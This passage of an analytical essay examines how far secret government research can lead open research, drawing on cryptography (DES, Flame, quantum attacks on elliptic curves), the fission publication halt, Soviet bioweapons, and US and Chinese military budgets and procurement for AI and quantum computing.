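The attack works only if the pattern survives six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries. That number of tries is far smaller than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but the attacker would have to make the target machine encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker had chosen.

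After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret because it worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Outsiders caught up gradually. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) applied it to DES in July of that year. IBM's lead was therefore about 16 years. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir added a late remark that Coppersmith had told them of IBM's earlier knowledge.

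The NSA's own lead may have been longer, since neither Coppersmith nor the agency has said when the NSA first knew. Coppersmith credits IBM with strengthening the S-boxes, but Dickie George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA, said in a conference talk that the agency had to change them, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

The published design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) contained evidence that its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was then secret. In 1976 Hellman and his colleagues worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the cipher's substitution tables. Because they didn't know about the attack, they could not tell whether the rules were meant to strengthen the cipher or to hide a weakness in it.

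IBM's designers may have been unaware of linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in 1993. It approximates a cipher with simple equations and works on messages the attacker has seen but did not choose. Coppersmith gives a rule that would have protected DES better against this attack and says that, as far as he remembers, the team did not use it. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that the arrangement of the S-boxes is among the 9% to 16% that offer the least protection. It suggests that the designers either didn't know about the attack or were defending against something more powerful. Nobody has published a clearly stronger attack on DES in the three decades since, so the first explanation is likelier for IBM. The NSA could still have known about linear cryptanalysis without telling the company.

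### Flame and its forged certificate

In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, espionage malware that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Its discovery gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine a secret technique.

The Flame malware spread by pretending to be a Windows update, which required Microsoft's digital signature. A Microsoft licensing system was still signing certificates with MD5, an old function that reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one that could approve software. When Microsoft signed the harmless certificate, the signature was also valid for the other.

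Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop the best public attack of this type and at first assumed that Flame used it. He instead found an unknown variant, and the institute concluded that Flame's design was partly "world-class cryptanalysis". In a fuller reconstruction, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens estimated that the secret attack took about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, about 27 times as many as the 2^44.55 needed for the published one. The attack required real expertise, but they found no sign of superior techniques.

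CWI thought Flame's makers might have been developing their variant before June 2009, when Stevens's faster attack became public. But they built on collision methods that Chinese researchers had announced in 2004, and academics had published a slower attack of the same type in 2007.

A state might also use an adequate tool and save its best one. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that this happened, because nobody then knew that outsiders could reconstruct an attack from a single certificate, and anyone worried about exposure could have used the free public software. A reviewer of their paper also pointed out that the makers would not have needed a new attack if they had had enough computing power for a brute-force search, about 2^65 computations. This puts a rough upper limit on their resources.

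### The halt in fission research papers

Nuclear physicists began keeping secrets before their governments asked them to. In early 1939 they found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, and leading British scientists agreed.

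Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused to withhold his team's fission results. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. The telegrams in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* point instead to a news release that made the French think American results were already public. Joliot's team published its estimate of neutrons per fission in April 1939, and the paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

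American physicists tried again in 1940 to withhold results, and succeeded. Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. The German programme was also secret, but secrecy did not put it ahead. According to Weart, publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

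In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and within weeks it controlled all American publication in the field. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that December, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*. According to APS News (2024), the first paper on it reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941, but the public did not learn of plutonium until August 1945. The lead was about four years and seven months, although part of it came from stopping open research rather than from working faster in secret.

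The lack of publications was itself a clue to secret research. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one. He had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and a colleague had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium can split spontaneously, and according to the bookseller Ptak, that important paper drew no public response.

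Flerov's reasoning was sound because the journals had been full of fission papers only three years earlier, and the leading researchers in a busy field do not all lose interest at once. He could not have drawn the same conclusion about a laboratory that had never published.

Flerov's letter was not the only cause of the Soviet bomb programme. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already urged military use of nuclear energy, relying largely on papers published abroad. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes Stalin's small first programme of late 1942 and early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a programme existed, but it took spies to find out what it was doing.

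### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose laboratories also made vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led an investigation which showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

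Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but badly underestimated its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Americans had made the opposite mistake over the "missile gap", when they overestimated Soviet forces.

The Soviet Union hid the scale of Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, for more than 15 years, but that does not mean its science was 15 years ahead. Biopreparat's founders wanted partly to catch up with Western molecular biology, and its scientists drew on openly published research. They did go further in turning germs into weapons, including strains that resisted antibiotics, but the United States had abandoned such work in 1969, so there was no open research to compare it with. The programme also shows that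 large projects can stay hidden. Its medical work gave outsiders an innocent explanation for the buildings they could see.

### The leads compared

The table leaves out the Soviet programme because nobody can date a lead for it.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Public | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
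| Key exchange | August 1976 on paper, earlier by Ellis's account | November 1976 | 3 months on paper, less than 3 years at most |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years, possibly more |
| Plutonium | January 1941 | August 1945 | 4 years 7 months, with open research halted |
| Knapsack encryption | Not anticipated | October 1977 | None |
| Linear cryptanalysis | Apparently unknown to IBM's designers | 1993 | None known |
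| Flame's collision attack | Possibly before June 2009 | 2007, faster version by June 2009 | None shown |

Forecasters who want to allow for hidden progress cannot estimate a typical lead from so few cases, and the cases are not a fair sample. Ellis explains that agencies normally release such secrets only once secrecy has no further benefit. The table therefore omits leads that are still useful, some of which could be longer than any it lists. Agencies also have little reason to publicise projects that failed or that outsiders overtook, so leads probably look more common than they are.

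Flame and the NSA's leaked quantum budget avoid part of this problem because they became public against an agency's wishes. Flame's attack required more computation than the public one, and the NSA seemed roughly level with European laboratories. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the secrets that agencies choose to release make secret research look better than it usually is.

### How far the record carries over

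Most of the clear leads come from cryptography, which needed few people and almost no equipment. Cocks found his method alone in an evening, and Coppersmith names only ten developers of DES. There was also little outside competition until DES gave academics a common problem to study. The NSA then lost its monopoly, George said in the talk that Route Fifty reported. In 2010, former NSA technical director Brian Snow estimated that the agency was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). He described the gap in the 1980s as huge (Pickens, *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*).

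Snow attributed the remaining lead to the NSA's practice of reading what outsiders publish without publishing its own work. This is a real advantage, but it depends on people having time to read. Cocks learned from a copy of *Scientific American* one lunchtime that academics had rediscovered his method. On the same panel as Snow, Shamir said he had searched hundreds of declassified titles from NSA journals without finding any significant research on public-key cryptography, and asked whether the agency had been far behind. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel may use different terms. The NSA may also have had no need to invent the method, because GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies.

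Some quantum computing research closely resembles this older work. PostQuantum argues that a small team can improve an algorithm or error-correction software without buying anything outsiders would notice, whereas building more qubits leaves a trail of orders for refrigerators and lasers. But a better algorithm is no use for codebreaking without a machine to run it, just as Cocks's method was no use to GCHQ without affordable hardware. The open field is also far larger than cryptography was in 1974, and an outside researcher needed only 63 days to match circuits that Google had withheld. A 16-year lead in quantum algorithms therefore seems unlikely, but a lead of a few years is plausible.

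AI has less in common with the cryptographic cases. One person can think of a better training method, but testing and using it at the frontier takes enormous numbers of chips. In that respect AI is closer to the wartime atomic bomb project, which stayed secret from the public but not from Soviet spies.

The state has also lost its lead in expertise. In 1972 a government bureau that needed cryptographers had to go to the NSA, while today the Pentagon relies on companies for its leading AI models. An agency would need both researchers and chips to get ahead of those companies in general capability.

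Research done by companies can still be kept secret, however. IBM, a private company, kept differential cryptanalysis secret for the sake of national security. A government could ask an AI company to do the same, and outsiders would probably mistake the silence for ordinary commercial confidentiality. The secret might not last the 16 years that IBM's did, because few of IBM's rivals were capable of finding the technique, whereas several AI companies in the United States and China are now working on the same problems.

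## What budgets and procurement records show

A secret research programme may never publish a result, but it still has to pay staff and buy equipment. Analysts therefore look for evidence of it in budgets, which show what a government plans to spend, and in procurement notices, which show what it wants to buy or who won the contract. These records reveal expensive projects more readily than cheap ones, so they are more useful for studying AI than quantum computing.

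### Quantum research in the American budget

The Pentagon divides its unclassified research budget into hundreds of lines called programme elements. For each one, it sends Congress a written justification that describes what the money has paid for and what it will pay for next. It also sorts the lines by the maturity of the work, from basic research to systems nearly ready for use, so analysts can sometimes track a technology as it moves out of the laboratory.

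In the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the justifications for 61 lines mentioned quantum technology, according to WISPRO's *Pentagon’s FY-26 budget reveals quantum tech linked to 61 different R&D programs*. The count shows that interest in quantum technology is widespread in the Pentagon, but it doesn't measure spending. A line that mentions a quantum sensor once among a dozen other projects counts as much as a line devoted to quantum computing. Adding up all 61 lines in full would greatly overstate quantum spending, while including only those with "quantum" in their titles could miss much of the work.

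The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in quantum computing, AI hardware, critical minerals and energy storage, among other things. Readers cannot tell from the document how much would go to quantum computers, and the Pentagon may not have decided.

### The classified share

The published tables include some secret programmes under lines called "Classified Programs", which give a sum without a description. Ordinary programmes can also contain secret money. Senate appropriators recommended $3.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for launching military satellites in fiscal 2027. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that $2.1 billion of the increase was a "classified adjustment", so more than half of the extra money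 had no public explanation.

Analysts can add up such entries to estimate secret spending in the defence budget, but the tables don't show whether an entry pays for a satellite or a quantum computer. The name of the service can also mislead, because the Air Force's budget has long included money that it passes on to other agencies.

Intelligence agencies disclose even less. Each year the US government releases one total for national intelligence and another for military intelligence, without dividing either by agency. Together they came to $106.3 billion for fiscal 2024. The leaked $79.7 million programme that included the NSA's quantum research was about 0.15% of the $52.6 billion national intelligence budget at the time, so nobody could have noticed from the totals if the agency had doubled it.

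### The latest requests for AI and autonomy

The sums for AI and autonomy are much larger, but it is hard to tell what they include. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Department of War assigned $102.5 billion of the reconciliation money to "next generation technology and autonomy". According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, that category includes $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

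Little of the drone money is for AI research. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. "Collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI research, gets $4.5 billion, or about 8% of the total.

Totals also vary with what each source groups together. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology. That total included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) reaches a similar total by adding the $53.6 billion for drones to $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. None of these figures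 is a total for AI, and the overview doesn't provide one. Calculating one would require deciding whether to include drones that people fly by remote control.

Congress also may not fund what the military requests. By mid-October 2026 it had not approved the $350 billion. The House had passed a budget resolution that proposed $60 billion instead, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The Senate's regular defence bill included an additional $3 billion for the working group, a small fraction of the requested increase. Treating the April request as money spent would therefore have greatly overstated the military build-up.

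### Could a secret AI programme match the companies?

Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment, gives a rough idea of what leading AI costs. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at as much as $740 billion, with about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

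That is about seven times the whole American intelligence budget for fiscal 2024 and 16 times the Pentagon's request for its own AI infrastructure. It is also more than two-thirds of the $1.07 trillion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for almost the entire military.

These comparisons exaggerate what a secret programme would need. The companies also build warehouses and rent out computing capacity to millions of customers, whereas a secret laboratory would mainly train models and run them for a limited number of officials. But even if it needed only a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend, that would be $74 billion a year, about 70% of the intelligence budget. To free that much money, the government would have to cut satellites, staff and other programmes so deeply that many people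 in Congress and industry would notice.

A secret programme that spent a hundredth of what the companies spend, or $7.4 billion a year, might fit within the classified budget lines. To match the companies, it would have to be vastly more efficient than they are, and they already have strong reasons to look for cheaper methods. A separate state laboratory is therefore very unlikely to be secretly matching the commercial frontier with its own funds.

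However, a government might not need a separate laboratory. It could ask a company for early access to an unreleased model, or pay the company to train a version on classified data. The extra cost would be small compared with the company's own spending, and probably wouldn't show in the company's published accounts. Budgets are therefore good evidence that no secret state laboratory rivals the AI companies, but they reveal little about secret work inside those companies.

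The same test rules out very little for quantum computing. A secret programme costing $1 billion a year would be more than ten times the size of the leaked NSA budget item but still less than 1% of the 2024 intelligence budget.

### What the Chinese military buys

China's published defence budget contains little detail, but the PLA advertises many of its purchases online. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The team searched for Chinese keywords and had an OpenAI model assess each notice separately. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The team's broad definition of AI included robotics, virtual reality and data processing.

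Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two. Large state-owned companies and established defence institutions won the most contracts individually, but 243 of the 338 were firms that did not describe themselves as state-owned. Together those firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. These firms are probably less independent of the state than they appear. The study relied on what they said about their own ownership, and it acknowledges that many almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties.

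State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the other firms. Their research institutes and laboratories won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the total value awarded to state-owned companies. These are defence laboratories in the ordinary sense, and many have little public presence, so the notices are a useful source on what they do.

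The sums are tiny by the standards of commercial AI. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, about as much as the four American companies spent on capital projects every 12 hours in 2025. Contracts on this scale could not have paid to develop a leading AI model, though they could pay to adapt one.

The study excludes classified documents and concludes that it "almost certainly underestimates" what the Chinese defence sector buys. It does not claim that its notices are representative. A company that does well on a public contract can later win others that the PLA offers only by invitation, so the notices may show the start of a relationship and miss the more important work that follows.

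Public notices omitted the price of more than a third of the contracts awarded to research institutions, compared with about a fifth of those awarded to companies. Some contract titles are also deliberately vague. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the military, won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is a rise of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The PLA may have bought more AI, or it may have published notices for a larger share of its purchases.

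### How much the notices leave out

An older study from the same research centre, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), gives a rare indication of how much Chinese military procurement is classified. It covers 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. About a quarter were classified, 14,024 as confidential and 2,270 as secret. Outsiders could see that these purchases existed but could learn little about them. The true share of classified purchases was probably higher, because the study's table has no column for top secret, the highest Chinese level.

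The proportion also depended on the stage of the purchase. About 52% of notices setting out a requirement were classified, compared with 13% of those announcing the winner of a competition. The PLA may have been more careful to hide what it lacked than what it bought, or it may have awarded its most sensitive contracts without listing them. Either way, the amount of purchasing a study misses will depend on which type of notice it uses.

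A widely cited estimate of Chinese military spending on AI also comes from the 2020 records. CSET found that 343 of the public equipment contracts, or 1.9%, were related to AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues applied that percentage to an equipment budget of about $86 billion and got roughly $1.6 billion a year. They call this a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much AI spending goes to research rather than equipment.

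"Floor" is too strong a word, however, because the calculation applies AI's share of the number of contracts, 1.9%, to a sum of money. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged only $240,000. If other equipment contracts were typically larger, AI's share of the money was below 1.9%, and the calculation overstates the spending it covers. Classified projects could easily make up the difference, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much was spent on them. The broader conclusion, that annual spending was in the low billions of dollars, is reasonable as a rough estimate.

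### What the Chinese military asks for

Award notices name suppliers but often give few technical details. Requests for proposals, in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites bids, contain more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests and read a large subset, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several uses.

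The researchers found the PLA experimenting in all these areas. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted systems to find American ships and submarines, or to create and detect deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests prototypes rather than finished weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

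Two of the cyber defence requests concerned quantum technology. One was for testing encryption designed to resist a quantum computer, and the other was for measuring the performance of quantum software. Neither was for a codebreaking machine, but that is very weak evidence that China isn't building one. The researchers selected documents for their connection to AI, and the PLA would be very unlikely to advertise such a project publicly.

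The authors were surprised by how specific some requests were, even on space and cyber operations. They think the PLA is probably trying to attract commercial suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the requests overrepresent technology that ordinary companies can provide, because a military laboratory has no need to advertise for something it builds itself.

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains no classified documents and cannot show whether any of the systems worked or entered service. The original requests are no longer online. The study gives no references to individual documents because the requests are sensitive, so other researchers who want to check a quotation have to ask the authors.

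*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by two of the same authors, McFaul and Bresnick, reports some findings from later requests. In one, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick also state that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. The request fits that view, since a laboratory with easy access to a large secret computing centre would have had little reason to advertise for 16 chips, although other laboratories may be better equipped. The article argues for tighter export controls, and it stresses that public documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA actually uses.

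### The uncertain cost of Chinese quantum research

Commentators usually rely on a single national total for Chinese quantum research, most often about $15 billion in government funding. The consulting firm McKinsey helped to popularise this figure through its *Quantum Technology Monitor*, which lists $15.3 billion for China in a comparison of announced government funding. Announced funding may arrive late, go to something else or never arrive.

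The national quantum laboratory in Hefei is the best-known example. In 2017 the press widely reported that it would cost about $10 billion. The laboratory now exists, but it has not published an operating budget, so outsiders can't check how much of that money it received or what it spends each year.

Comparing the $15 billion figure with another country's budget also requires knowing the period it covers. The total works out to $3 billion a year if China spent it over five years, but only $1 billion a year over 15. Commentators who compare the whole sum with one year of American funding may overstate China's effort many times over.

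In its study of Chinese quantum technology, MERICS mentions a reported figure of $150 billion, ten times the usual estimate, but says it could not verify it. Such a number could come from counting a fund for many technologies as though it were all for quantum research. In March 2025, for instance, Chinese officials announced a state-backed venture fund that they expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for fields including quantum technology, AI and hydrogen energy. The $150 billion figure may have nothing to do with this fund.

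The higher figure is also implausible. Even spread over ten years, it would mean spending $15 billion a year on a field that still employs relatively few specialists. A programme that size would need so many staff, suppliers and buildings that outsiders would probably see signs of it. The lower figure is more believable, but the many reports that copy it from McKinsey don't make it more reliable.

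### What the Pentagon knows about its own projects

The US government does not always have correct figures on its own military AI work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects left out classified activities and that the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing it. None of the department's nine AI strategies and related plans fully described the money and other resources that the work would need.

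Part of the difficulty was deciding what to count. The Pentagon did not issue a common set of AI terms until September 2023, so before then two offices could have disagreed about whether the same software counted as AI. Secrecy probably makes counting harder, since officials who compile a department-wide list may not have access to every compartment.

The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed the one about the inventory because the department produced a roadmap with milestones and completion dates. The roadmap confirms that a plan exists, but not that the inventory is now complete or includes classified work.

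The Pentagon has yet to complete one recommendation, which is to define what each of its organisations is responsible for when they work together on AI. Officials hoped to publish a charter in October 2024 and a fuller directive soon afterwards. The charter appeared that November, but the department had to revise it after a reorganisation in August 2025. In August 2026 officials told the auditors that they expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the original report.

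The Pentagon also has trouble keeping track of what it learns from buying AI. In 2026 GAO reported on 13 AI purchases at four agencies and recommended that all four, including the Pentagon, require staff to collect lessons systematically. The agencies agreed. The Pentagon's AI inventory may still be incomplete, so a rival who obtained all of it might not learn of every project.

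## What publications show and what silence means

Unlike budgets, which reflect what governments hope to get from their laboratories, papers and patents record some of what the laboratories have achieved. Anyone can collect them in bulk, so analysts use them to compare countries. But laboratories choose what to publish. In 2026 Google announced a way to break widely used encryption with fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed, but hid how it worked. The announcement started an argument about whether such research should be published at all.

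### Counting papers and patents

To measure a country's research, analysts search a database for papers on a subject and assign them to countries by the addresses of the authors' institutions. The totals depend on how analysts count joint papers. A paper with three authors in China and one in the United States counts as one paper for each country under whole counting, but as three-quarters of a paper for China and a quarter for the United States under fractional counting. The totals depend on the search terms too, because a search for "quantum" also finds basic physics that has little to do with computers or sensors.

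China publishes more quantum papers than any other country, but many have little influence. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, therefore compares countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers. In the December 2025 update of its *Critical Technology Tracker*, China led in 66 of 74 technologies, but the United States led in quantum computing. Citations take years to build up, and researchers in a large national community may cite one another more than outsiders cite them. The measure also suits universities better than companies, which can build a leading machine and describe it in only a few papers.

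Patents cover more of the companies' work, but patent offices normally don't publish an application until 18 months after the first filing. Companies sometimes file to impress investors, and Chinese local governments have subsidised applications, which raised the number without necessarily improving the inventions. Secret inventions are missing altogether. The United States withholds them with secrecy orders, and China has a separate system that keeps defence patents unpublished until officials declassify them.

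Co-authorship can connect researchers to a military institution even when their subject looks civilian. MERICS has used it to look for AI papers that European researchers wrote with Chinese military institutions. Analysts match authors' addresses against a list of institutions they have drawn up, so the result depends heavily on the list. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology would be on any list. Northwestern Polytechnical University is formally civilian but does military work, and including universities like it can greatly increase the count. A shared paper proves that people worked together, but it doesn't prove that the armed forces used the result.

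The addresses listed on papers can also be false. Joske (2018), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, found that some Chinese military scientists had gone abroad claiming to work for civilian-sounding institutes that did not exist. A count that searched only for the official names of military institutions would have missed their papers.

Even a perfect count of publications would cover only what institutions released. A correct published result shows the minimum its authors can do, and they may be able to do much more. PostQuantum therefore treats published quantum results as a minimum and advises forecasters to test what would follow if the real frontier were one or two years ahead of them. It also mentions a suggestion, which it could not verify, that Chinese papers trail Chinese capability by 18 to 24 months.

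### Google's hidden circuits

Google's announcement concerned elliptic-curve encryption, which relies on a rule for "adding" two points on a curve to get a third. A user starts with a public point and adds it to itself a secret number of times. The secret number is the private key, and the resulting point, which the user publishes, is the public key. Calculating the public key is quick, but an ordinary computer has no practical way to recover the private key from the two points. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover it by performing point additions on a superposition of many inputs. Those additions account for most of the computation, so a more efficient circuit for adding points reduces the computing resources needed for the whole attack.

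*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the computing resources needed to attack the curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates require a lot of resources on an error-corrected machine and largely determine how long the calculation takes.

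At about 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half the calculation depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing a public key. The Bitcoin network takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, which might give the attacker time to redirect it. The team estimated that a superconducting machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

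Google's researchers had published their earlier attack designs in full. This time they argued that defenders needed to know how much computing power an attack would require, but that the circuits might help an attacker. People who find a software flaw commonly keep the details secret until users have had time to install a fix. Replacing elliptic-curve encryption will take years, so Babbush and colleagues considered it reasonable to withhold the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

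Google published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. Such a proof demonstrates that someone has a solution without revealing it. The team wrote a program that runs a point-addition circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stops if an answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the circuit does conventional arithmetic when it receives one input at a time. The program generates the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so Google could not simply pick inputs that its circuit handled well. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have had essentially no chance of passing every test. Other software then produced a short proof that the program had run to the end on a circuit that Google kept secret.

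The proof covered a single point addition, and the full attack needs 28. Including the table lookups that each addition also requires, the version of the attack with fewer qubits uses about 81 million Toffoli gates, within Google's limit of 90 million. The estimate of half a million physical qubits depends on separate assumptions about error rates and wiring, which the proof did not test.

The proof also depended on the program being free of bugs, and it wasn't. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a better result in April. Google's program did not check that every instruction in a circuit was valid, so a Trail of Bits researcher could use invalid codes to make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as input and output, which let the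 researcher erase information in a way no real quantum circuit can.

Google's unpatched software accepted a proof that the forged circuit needed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when it really used about six million. Google then fixed the bugs, and its own scientific results were unaffected. But anyone relying on the proof was trusting programmers instead of quantum physicists. The researcher found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program, so publishing it improved the test even though the circuit stayed secret.

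### Oratomic's open estimate

On the same day as Google's announcement, the Californian start-up Oratomic published its own estimates openly. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that hold single atoms in beams of light and move them. Because these machines can bring distant atoms together, they can use error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. The team's codes need about three physical qubits for each logical qubit in memory, while the grid-like code that Google assumed needs hundreds.

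Using fewer qubits makes the computation slower. Oratomic estimates that a machine with 11,961 qubits would take about 264 days to find one elliptic-curve key, while one with about 26,000 would take ten days. Both estimates assume that the machine completes a round of error checks every millisecond, which the team says may require further development. Maria Violaris, a physicist at the company Oxford Quantum Circuits, says in Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* that the smallest design mostly combines techniques that laboratories have already demonstrated separately. She considers the faster design more speculative.

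Oratomic took the number of logical operations from Google's paper. Google's published figures were therefore enough for another company to calculate what its own hardware would need, without having to reproduce the circuits in its own paper.

Oratomic warned in a separate disclosure statement, quoted by PostQuantum, that further progress "may not be externally visible". Much of the remaining work is small improvements in design, control and software, which a laboratory could make on a machine it already owns. If the laboratory did not publish them, the public record would not show that the machine had improved.

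### Sixty-three days

Google kept its circuits secret, but comparable ones were soon public. At the beginning of June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave their full design and code. Schrottenloher works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. His circuits used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

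The most demanding part of adding two points is a division, which needs a version of Euclid's method for finding common factors. A quantum circuit cannot just discard the intermediate numbers, because leftover traces would spoil the calculation. Schrottenloher's circuit keeps a compact record of the choices made at each step, then replays it to build the answer. The idea came from an earlier paper on a different algorithm.

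Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that his team at Google had described the multiplication technique in that earlier paper, four months before announcing the attack. Attack circuits use the same adders and multipliers as harmless ones, so Google would have had to hide much more of its research to protect this result. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year.

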